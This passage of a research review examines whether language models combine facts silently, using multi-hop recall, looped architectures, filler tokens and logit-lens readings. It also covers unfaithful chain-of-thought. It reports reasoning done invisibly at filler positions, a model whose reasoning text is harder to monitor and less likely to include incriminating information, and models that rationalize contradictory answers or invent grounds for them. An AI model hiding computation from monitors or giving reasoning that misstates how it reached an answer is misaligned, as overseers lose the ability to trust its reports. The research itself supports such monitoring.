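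To check this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the last layer's activations from those at layer 5 with a linear formula. The prediction was nearly perfect for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers add little. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were doing substantial computation there. They also replaced the activations for a bridge entity with activations for the same entity from a different fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer more often after the swap. The lower layers had therefore learned to represent the bridge entity consistently, and the model was failing at the second lookup.

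This fits both results from Balesni and colleagues. In the fully invented triplets, the test birthplaces had appeared in training only on their own (the bottom row of the table). In the mixed questions, the invented fact always came first, and the second fact was about something like Scala, which had presumably appeared in many combinations during pretraining (the second row). If Zhang and colleagues are right, models should fail when a real fact comes first and an invented one second. Balesni and colleagues didn't test that order, so their conclusion that one natural fact is enough may be too broad.

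It also suggests why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help. The layers that stored Hay's birthplace had learned it from text containing the name "Hay". The activations that the network produces for "Russ's spouse" may stand for the same person in a form those layers can't use. Balesni and colleagues had similarly guessed that the form the bridge entity takes as the output of one lookup may not work as the input to the next. Writing the name out avoids the mismatch, because a written word always enters the network in the same form.

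### Exposure during pretraining

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in ordinary English. The researchers pretrained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, employer, friend and enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of questions that required combining two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Models with 124 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

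Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data, in nine formats. Statements that left out the friend's name, used alone, raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 54% in plain English and 71% in a structured format. The best mixture of formats reached 76%. Statements that named the friend had no effect by themselves. For people who appeared in no two-hop statement, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% whatever the format, as did accuracy on three-hop questions for everyone.

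They conclude that people must appear in such combinations in the pretraining data before a model can combine facts about them without writing. The experiment doesn't show which person must have appeared, because friends and enemies always came from the same group, so anyone left out of the two-hop statements had a friend who was also left out. The mixed questions in Balesni's experiment suggest that the requirement applies mainly to the second fact, since the fictional programmers weren't in the model's training data before fine-tuning.

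Even the 76% may overstate how often the model combined separately stored facts. The pretraining data for those people included two-hop statements, so the model could have stored some of the combined facts directly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

### Sending activations through the same layers again

If the second lookup fails because it happens in layers that haven't learned the fact, one remedy is to let the network use its lower layers twice. This is called recurrent depth. A network built this way, called a looped transformer, passes its activations through the same block of layers more than once, with the same weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layers of computation. The model can then use a name that emerges at layer 20 on the first pass to look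 up a birthplace stored at layer 10 on the second.

Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their model the same weights as the bottom four. With some further adjustments, accuracy rose to 84% on questions where both facts had appeared only on their own, and to 66% on natural-language questions built from real data. A version based on the Llama design reached 54% and 62%, respectively. The network's representation of the bridge entity also became more similar to the one in the first layer, rising from about 0 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is unrelated and 1 is identical in direction.

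But looping doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that experiments of this kind usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When they trained on every token, both looped and standard transformers answered almost no questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. This test is also stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues used, in which about 19 of each entity's 20 facts were available for two-hop training, so nearly every bridge entity had already served as a bridge in training.

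Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that feed the bridge entity into the second pass as a token embedding, the list of numbers that represents a written word at the input to the bottom layer. The second pass gets the same kind of input as it would from a written name, though no name is written. Two of the three variants answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When trained on every token, they improved for a while and then got worse, even though they still recalled both facts.

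### Larger models and real facts

The experiments with invented facts used small models or models from 2024. On real facts, recent models do much better. One set of test questions chains together facts that rarely have anything to do with each other, such as the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Without any written reasoning, the results included:

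| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from plain prompts, without the filler tokens that raise both models' scores. GPT-4's figure may come from whichever prompt gave it the highest score. If so, the improvement since then is even larger. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the test used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. A few answers might still have involved hidden reasoning. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

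These results are consistent with the findings about exposure. A model may need practice at using a fact as a second step without needing practice at the particular chain. The web probably contains no sentence linking selenium to a state motto, but it contains many that use atomic numbers, or the order in which states joined the Union, as a step toward something else.

Retrieval seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables of all the needed facts, and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It did worse than Opus 4 when it had to retrieve the facts from its weights.

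It also helps if neither lookup depends on the other. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, 87% of the time, compared with 46% for two-hop questions. The two tests used somewhat different facts, but the gap is large. This supports the earlier suggestion that a network can more easily combine facts it can look up in parallel, such as Lewis's two bearings.

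### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can follow considerably longer chains. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a city's international airport is named. Four versions of the question identify the city in increasingly indirect ways:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
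|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Both models had to give the answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 runs of a single question, so the table shows how reliably the models handled this chain, not six-step questions in general. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% is too large for that. The added fact, where Einstein was born, is so well known that Astra surely knows it. The model seems to have had trouble fitting one more lookup into the time available before its answer.

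Accuracy depends on more than the number of hops. Another question asks for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered this correctly every time, even when the question replaced "sake" with "the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white". Those extra steps may add little difficulty because the description of the flag is almost a synonym for Japan. Sol got 0% on the short version and 5% on the long one.

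*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) also reports results on a task called n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops. Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly without reasoning text, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The post doesn't specify whether the prompt lists the links in each chain or the model has to recall them. If the prompt lists them, the task resembles the one with tables, which Opus 4.5 did much better on than recall. The result would then show that Astra can do many sequential steps silently, but not that it can retrieve ten separate facts from its weights and join them. The questions about Belgrade and Einstein do require recall, and on those Astra was already failing most of the time at about six steps.

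The same post gives a rough estimate of how much Astra can do without writing on other tasks. It uses a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The post estimates that Astra's time horizon without reasoning text is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra got nearly everything right on so many of the tests that the fitted curve became unreliable, so the estimate includes ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks on which the model scores zero. Without them, the same method gives two and a half hours. Results varied a lot between tests, with Astra rising from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku.

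### How much recurrent depth explains

Astra's improvement came with a reported change in architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model. Several OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details of the architecture later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, doesn't mention looping, but it acknowledges that Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information.

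A looped model can still write out its reasoning, but it does more computation between one word and the next. Astra's extra computation may be modest, since Pachocki said the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 answered only about one in ten two-hop questions correctly, so depth alone can't account for the difference. Looping could also help by giving the network a second chance to use facts stored in its early layers. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, but Zhang and Chen's results are a reason for caution.

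Training is the obvious alternative explanation, because scores had already risen severalfold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Astra differs from Sol in much more than its architecture. Separating the two explanations would require training a looped and an unlooped model of similar size on the same data and comparing them on the same chains.

### Memorized answers and shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show integration if the model memorized the combined fact, such as the link between Yoko Ono and "Imagine", or used a clue in the question to guess the answer without identifying the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues that attributes most, but not all, of models' earlier success on real two-hop questions to memorization.

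Neither explanation works well for Astra. Its questions were new and strange enough that the answers are unlikely to have been in the training data. A model could guess the inventor in the airport question without following the river, because few capitals have an airport named after an inventor. But that clue is the same in all four versions, so if Astra had relied on it alone, describing the city less directly shouldn't have lowered its accuracy from 100% to 20%.

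A model can also combine facts and use a shortcut at the same time. Balesni and colleagues mention that Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes two-hop questions and found both a route through the bridge entity and a more direct one. Because both routes raise the probability of the same word, there may be no clear answer to whether such a model combined the facts or took a shortcut.

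The ability to combine facts without writing also doesn't show that a model does so when it is free to write. Astra can answer the Belgrade question without text, but if it writes down the inventor's name first, it may then rely on the written name. An experimenter could test this by replacing that name with another inventor's and letting the model continue. If the answer changed to match the replacement, the model was relying on the written name in that case.

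Without the text, the network usually fails on the longer versions of the question, on most two-hop questions in older models, and on newly learned facts that the model has never used as a second step. These cases give stronger evidence that the text is part of the integration. Writing out a reconciliation of two beliefs could therefore be necessary in one model but not in its successor, or necessary only until the model has encountered the second belief in enough other contexts.

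## Whether content-free filler tokens can stand in for reasoning text

When a model writes out the steps of a multi-hop question, the name or number that links the facts enters the text, and the model gets more token positions to compute at before it answers. Experimenters can separate these two effects by replacing the reasoning text with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300.

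If dots help as much as words, the benefit comes from the extra computation and the wording doesn't matter. If dots don't help at all, the benefit comes from what the words say. For results in between, one can work out how much of the benefit filler recovers:

share recovered = (accuracy with filler − accuracy with neither) ÷ (accuracy with reasoning text − accuracy with neither)

Suppose a model scores 40% without reasoning text or filler, 50% with filler and 80% with reasoning text. Filler then raises the score by 10 points, which is 25% of the 40-point gain from reasoning text. The extra token positions can achieve this much alone. This doesn't show that a quarter of the written reasoning was unused, because the model may use the words to reach the same answers in a different way.

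### From no benefit to a large one

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with dots, using up to as many tokens as its longest written reasoning for the question. Compared with answering without reasoning, the dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks, and accuracy fell slightly on some. Written reasoning had raised accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%. They concluded that extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning text. That conclusion is fair for their model, but another model might have learned to use the extra tokens.

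Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens in place of reasoning text. They trained a small four-layer network from scratch on a puzzle about lists such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. The network has to decide whether any three items add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. Here, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Filler mostly adds room for parallel work, so it suits this puzzle, which splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items and, in the next layer, check whether a third item completes the set. On lists of twelve three-digit items, the network scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

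The network needed special training to do this. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, the dots didn't help. It also needed training on written solutions whose steps didn't depend on one another. When they used solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, which are much more like ordinary reasoning, the network failed to learn to use the dots in eight runs out of nine. Whatever its training, a transformer with any practical number of dots can still solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve. If a standard conjecture is right, dots therefore can't help it determine whether a route connects two points in an arbitrary graph, though enough written steps can.

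More recent large models benefit from filler without such training. On the questions about atomic numbers and state mottoes, counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model stayed at or near chance even with filler. When asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered "lead" in 20% of attempts without filler and 80% with it.

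Filler also helps GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics, where its baseline was 77%, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Ten counting tokens added about 2 points, 100 added 9.5 and 500 added 12.4, while 1,000 did no better than 500. So 500 filler tokens recovered more than half of the points Astra had been missing. Astra reportedly has recurrent depth, but that doesn't seem to have made extra positions redundant. On most other tasks filler added little, often because Astra was already near 100%. On one set of numerical strategy questions, ten tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

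### Why a gain in accuracy isn't enough

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested counting tokens on 13 recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 11 points on arithmetic with several operations and 10 on multiplying four-digit numbers, while several other models gained nothing on either. Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is hard to trust. When asked to produce counting tokens, the model wrote out real reasoning in about 90% of its outputs, so the researchers had to discard those outputs, and the remaining questions may have been easier.

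They also gave a few models 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, colors and the digits of pi. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5, but the choice mattered a lot for Qwen3-235B, even though the filler had nothing to do with the question. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers worked almost as well as animal names alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. With Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut accuracy on multiplication from 91% to zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs.

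On multiplication problems without worked examples, counting tokens raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. In a further control, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so those positions had no access to the question. Accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have used the filler positions to work on the problem, so the gain must have come from something else, such as a change in how attention spreads over the text.

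This doesn't seem to be the usual explanation in Opus 4.5. Filler placed before the question also can't carry information from it, and it added only 1.6 points on multiplication, compared with 8.9 for filler placed after the question. But the Qwen result means that better accuracy with filler doesn't by itself show that a model has combined any information at the filler positions. Researchers have to look at the activations there to find out.

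### Four tasks on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with two very large models whose weights are public. Each prompt gave five worked examples, then a question, some filler and a demand for the answer alone. The table shows accuracy without filler and with a good amount of it:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
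| One recalled number plus a given one | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not tested |
| Two recalled numbers | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | Find 2b − 29, given that a = 50 and b = 2a − 21 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 had an easier set of equations, so its last figure isn't comparable with DeepSeek's. The equations produced the largest gains, but the prompt supplies every number, so the models don't need to recall any facts. Those gains show that the models can calculate without writing out the steps, which is little evidence about fragmented beliefs. Adding two recalled numbers is the closest of the four tasks to joining fragments, and DeepSeek gained only three points on it. Filler changed DeepSeek's answer from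 wrong to right on about 9% of all questions in that task, so it must also have changed a fair number of right answers to wrong ones.

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on the first task. Filler before the question didn't help. Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a later version that its developer trained to reason at length. With its reasoning switched off, filler raised its accuracy on the task with two recalled numbers from 39% to 48%. When it wrote its own filler before solving equations, 25 dots raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 25 counting tokens raised it to 46%.

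The researchers then looked at where each position's attention went in DeepSeek V3. The position that produces the answer spends most of its attention on the instructions and worked examples, with or without filler. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 16%, at layer 40. With filler, only 3% to 4% goes to the question at that layer, and 13% to 18% goes to the filler. The filler positions attend to the question and to earlier filler, so information seems to travel from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

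### Reading 77, 35 and 112 from the dots

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the filler positions contain. A language model normally turns its top layer's activations into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a lower layer, which shows what the model would write if the network stopped there. It needs no training, unlike a probe.

In one example, the two atomic numbers are 77 and 35, which belong to iridium and bromine, and the correct answer is 112. The model gets this wrong without filler and right with it. Readings from 244 similar questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, each with ten dots, suggest how the sum comes about:

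1. The first number becomes readable at the label "Filler:", just before the dots. There, at layer 50 of about 60, the lens would show 77. Over the 244 questions, it showed the right first number at this spot 79% of the time.
2. The second number, 35, is clearest at one of the dots, at layer 51. The lens showed the right second number there 58% of the time.
3. The sum, 112, is clearest at the position where the answer begins, at layer 59. It was right there 88% of the time.

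The two recalled numbers are readable in almost the same layers but at different positions, and the sum appears in later layers. This is what we would expect if the network can look up both facts in parallel, as it could with Lewis's two bearings. The third reading is less informative than the others because a layer so close to the output has to favor whatever the model is about to write.

When the model answers correctly without filler, the sum is just as visible at the answer position as it is with filler. The two numbers are fainter there and no longer appear in separate places. Filler may therefore help by giving each number its own position.

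Brauer and colleagues also tested whether another language model could recover the two numbers without seeing the question. They pooled the readings from all the filler positions and showed the model the 50 strongest tokens for each question. One list included the Chinese character for boron, the word "Neptune" and the numbers 5 and 93, which are the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. The second model identified both numbers for 82% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 90% of Kimi K2's.

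Some of this success must have come from the second model's own knowledge of chemistry. When the researchers replaced both correct numbers in the lists with random ones, it still named the right pair 39% of the time for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi K2, presumably from the names of the elements. The 82% and 90% therefore overstate how often the correct numbers stood out in the lists. But the lists did contain information about the particular question, since the second model almost never succeeded when it received the list from a different one.

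### Moving the dots from one question to another

Like a probe's reading, a number found with the lens may have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues transplanted activations between questions. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 40, which is 75, and another asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 40, which is 109. The experimenter runs the model on both questions. In the Mozart run, the experimenter replaces only what later positions can read from the filler, using the corresponding activations from the Elizabeth run. If the filler holds the recalled age, 109 should become more likely.

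In 500 pairs with 100 dots each, the answer to the donor question rose from about the 96th most likely token to about the 11th. But the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. The figure was 22% when the model had originally answered the donor question correctly and the recipient question incorrectly.

With equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of cases, but only 6% of all cases ended in the other question's answer. Most of the changes corrupted the calculation without transferring the other question's result.

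A more precise version used pairs of questions that shared one element and differed in the other, with 50 dots each. When the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the lens could often read the first number, the effect on the answer's rank was 93% as large as when they transplanted all 53 filler positions. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect. So the numbers influence the answer from the positions where the lens can read them. Outright swaps were even rarer here, at 7% for the first number and 3% for the second when the researchers transplanted all the filler.

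Such low rates suggest that the filler influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it. The model can still attend to the original question from the answer position and may retrieve Mozart's age again. A transplanted number may also fit badly with the activations around it. The transplants support the claim that the models compute something useful over the dots, but they don't show that the answer depends only on what the dots contain.

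### Both numbers present, but no sum

When a model gets the sum of two atomic numbers wrong, it may have failed to recall one of them, or it may have recalled both and failed to add them. The logit lens gives some idea of which it was. In the next table, "readable" means that a number was among the two strongest numbers in the pooled readings from ten dots:

| Model and result | Questions | Both recalled numbers readable | Correct sum readable |
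|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right | 244 | 34% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 756 | 55% | 2% |
| Kimi K2, right | 330 | 72% | 11% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 670 | 82% | 1% |

The recalled numbers are easier to read when the model is wrong. Brauer and colleagues explain that the sum then doesn't take up any of the top places, leaving more room for the two numbers. On many of the questions they got wrong, the models had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them.

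This closely resembles Stalnaker's machine before anyone adds component C. One part of the network holds 77 and another holds 35, but nothing produces their sum, 112. Both are active at the same time, a few tokens apart, so activating two fragments together is not always enough to integrate them.

Another explanation is that the model miscalculated, like Schwarz's bad chess player. The table counts only the correct sum, so a model that arrived at 113 instead of 112 would also appear in the "wrong" row with no sum readable. Yet that model would have used both numbers, so it would have joined them incorrectly rather than failed to join them. The wrong answers could help separate these cases. If they cluster around the true sum, the model probably tried to add and made an error. If they are often 77 or 35, it probably never joined the two numbers.

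If the network really doesn't combine the numbers, the findings on multi-hop questions suggest two possible reasons. First, it may retrieve the numbers too late to add them. They are most readable at around layer 50, when few layers remain, although the network may have retrieved them earlier in a form the lens can't detect. Second, the numbers may be in a form that the layers responsible for addition can't use, as with names that a network has retrieved but never read as words. Writing "iridium is 77 and bromine is 35" would solve both problems.

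Failures on the other tasks don't all fit this pattern. When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong letter for a capital city, the city's name was readable in 48% of cases, compared with 58% when it gave the right letter. For Kimi K2 the figures were 42% and 58%. In some of the failures, the model probably hadn't retrieved the capital.

### What changes when the model writes the steps

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with real reasoning text, using 500 sets of equations for DeepSeek V3. In the example in their prompt, one variable is 50 and a second is twice the first minus 21. The question asks for twice the second minus 29. The successive values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, and the researchers looked for them in the activations:

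| What follows the question | Where the values are readable |
|---|---|
| The answer at once | All at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones |
| 25 dots, then the answer | In the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread over the dots |
| Written steps, then the answer | Each value just before the place where the model writes it |

With filler tokens, the model seems to do its usual silent calculation over more token positions. When it writes out the steps, it handles one value at a time, and 158 becomes readable only after it has reached 79 and written it down.

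Part of this result was bound to appear, since a model's activations favor whatever it is about to write, as in Han's experiments. The more interesting part is that later values don't show up in the same way until the model has written the earlier ones. If the network had solved the whole problem before writing, we might expect to find 129 in its activations near the start of the text. On this task, the readings fit better with the view that the model joins the values by writing the text than with the view that the text reports a result the network already has.

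The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from average readings over many examples of a single task. Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the two ways of calculating are fundamentally different. The worked examples also made the model write its steps in a fixed format, and the lens could have missed an early answer in a form that doesn't correspond to a token. The model is also unlikely to know the answer to a system of equations in advance, so the same comparison on easy recall questions might well give a different result.

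### From what a model can do to what it does

As with multi-hop questions, a model's success without reasoning text doesn't show that it works the same way when it can write out its reasoning. The Kimi K2.5 experiments have the same limitation, because the researchers suppressed the model's ordinary reasoning before measuring the effect of filler.

Filler is also a poor replacement for reasoning text in general. Baherwani and colleagues note that it improved results on their tasks much less than written reasoning did. The results on four-hop questions and Pfau's theoretical limit suggest that this is because extra positions help little when each step of a problem needs the result of the one before. So when reasoning text improves a model's answers to such questions, the extra computing space is unlikely to be the main reason.

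The clearest internal results also come from tasks that break down into steps that each have a definite value, such as a number or the name of a city. Researchers can use the logit lens to look for 112 because it is the only correct sum. The Nassau Street example has no such value to look for. If a model weighs the evidence for "east-west" against the evidence for "north-south", the result may be a change in how strongly the activations support each bearing, which need not correspond to any single word.

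One could still run the filler test on such a case. Suppose a model answers "east-west" at once but "northeast-southwest" after a row of dots. It would have done so without any written reconciliation, but the dots might only have given it more computation to recall the gazetteer entry. The experimenter could then transplant the dots from a version of the question in which the prompt gives a different bearing for the railroad. If the answer changed to match that bearing, the dots would be carrying the belief about the railroad into the conclusion. If the answer stayed the same, the test would show little, since even with simple sums the transplants usually failed to change the answer to the donor's.

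## Whether reasoning text resolves contradictory beliefs or covers them

The multi-hop and filler experiments mostly used consistent facts. When a model's beliefs contradict each other, researchers can learn little from a single answer about what happened to the belief it doesn't reflect. They can learn more by asking the same question twice, in forms that call for opposite answers. If the model contradicts itself and gives plausible reasons both times, the reasoning text hasn't resolved the conflict.

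### Questions asked in both directions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) built 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that compare two things, such as whether one film came out later than another. The second question in each pair swaps the two names, so the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Most of the films, people and places are obscure. The prompts contain no planted hints. This matters because tests of whether a model admits to using a hint can overstate unfaithfulness, as Zaman and Srivastava warn in work cited by Barez and colleagues.

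Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times. A model that guesses will sometimes contradict itself by chance, so a pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same kind, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points from an even split.
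3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

The first condition means giving the same answer at least 15 times out of 20. If *a* is the share of correct answers on the question whose answer is "yes", and *b* is the share on the other question, the model answers "yes" 10a + 10(1 − b) = 10 + 10(a − b) times. This count reaches 15 when a − b is 0.5.

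One pair concerned the Ajay River in India, at about 23 degrees north, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina at about 24 degrees south. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts (99%) when asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, so its accuracy on that question was at most 37%.

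For the first question, the model typically wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and that a place there can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. For the second, it often wrote that the two places are on different continents, so "south of" doesn't meaningfully apply. Answering "no" to both would be consistent for someone who always rejected such comparisons, but the model relied on one to answer the first question.

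### How often it happens

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models from six developers, plus one model without instruction training. Some of the results were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
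| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the current ones. The rates show that the behavior exists, but not how common it is now.

The lowest figure represents only two pairs, and it is low partly because the model was cautious about choosing an answer. With the small thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to choose at least once in ten attempts on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the large budget. About 80% of the pairs it failed with the large budget were ones where it had sometimes declined with the small one. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in those cases, the model often ended its longer reasoning by inventing grounds for an answer.

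Ambiguous questions also make the low unfaithfulness rates hard to interpret. After filtering, one of the researchers judged about 2% of the pairs ambiguous, which is more than the unfaithfulness rate of the best models. One flagged pair asked about the area of the city of Mérida, which is 27 square kilometers in one edition of Wikipedia and 59 in another. Misunderstandings could explain all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's unfaithful pairs, but could hardly explain GPT-4o-mini's roughly 650.

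### A lean toward one answer, or different facts for different wordings

Arcuschin and colleagues favor the explanation that the model leans toward "yes" or "no" on a certain kind of question, and the text then rationalizes that answer. They also consider that the wording of the question may change what the model recalls, which then determines the answer. They say they haven't definitively established the direction of causation.

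The second explanation is fragmentation in the philosophers' sense, and it fits in one of Elga and Rayo's access tables:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| "Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro?" | The river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern |
| "Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" | The two places are on different continents, too far apart to compare |

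If this is what happens, each piece of reasoning could be a faithful account of how the model reached that answer. Lewis would have sincerely explained his belief about the street while standing on it and his belief about the railroad while on the train. The two explanations would have contradicted each other without either being a rationalization. So a contradiction between two reasoning texts doesn't prove that one of them misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

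Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to a pair of questions about Californian ZIP codes fit both explanations. The model stated that ZIP codes increase from west to east in two of ten answers to one question, and that they increase from east to west in three of ten answers to the reversed question. In the published examples, each rule led to "yes". The model may have stored both rules and retrieved a different one each time, or it may have produced whichever rule supported the answer it was going to give.

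### How far the evidence for rationalization goes

Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to sort the unfaithful pairs by what had changed between the two answers. In the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, only the stated facts changed in a median of 52% of pairs, such as when the two answers gave different release dates for the same film. In a median of 18%, the argument changed but the facts didn't. They conclude that differences in retrieval can't explain this second group.

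That conclusion is too strong. A model has to retrieve both the latitudes of two places and a standard for comparing them, and fragments can contain rules as well as facts. In the Ajay River example, the hemispheres don't appear in the second piece of reasoning, so the model may not have retrieved the relevant facts there either. The sorting is also rough, since the raters' agreement on these fine categories was only moderate.

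They also note that when the facts change between a question and its reverse, the model tends to give the correct value for one and a wrong value for the other, which they take as a sign of motivated selection. But their criteria for including a pair nearly guarantee this pattern, because the model must be mostly right on one question and mostly wrong on the other. If the argument stays the same and only the dates differ, the dates have to be mostly adequate for one question and wrong for the other, whatever made them differ.

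A lean toward one answer across a whole class of questions is better evidence, because random variation in recall should produce wrong "yes" answers about as often as wrong "no" answers. But the wording of a question could also affect recall systematically. "Did X come out later than Y?" could suggest a late date for X, and the model would then answer "yes" both to this question and to the one with X and Y swapped. This would explain a lean toward "yes" more naturally than a lean toward "no", and the models showed both.

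The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from the prompt, before any reasoning, to predict how often the model would answer "yes" to a given kind of question. The best probe accounted for about 67% of the variation among kinds of question it hadn't trained on. This suggests that the model's lean toward yes or no is partly present before the reasoning text begins. But the probe's target was one number for each kind of question, so the result doesn't show that the model had already settled its answer to any particular question. A general representation of "questions about latitude" could be enough to predict the lean, whatever causes it.

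The probe's position raises another doubt. It read the activations at a colon, and the only colon in the published prompt comes after the topic and before the question. If the researchers used that colon, the model hadn't yet processed the two things it was meant to compare. They propose steering along the probe's direction to see whether the lean changes, but they haven't done it.

The clearest case of rationalization in their data involves two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, answered "yes" in 25 of 25 attempts when asked whether *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* did. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but dated the other film sometimes before that year and sometimes after.

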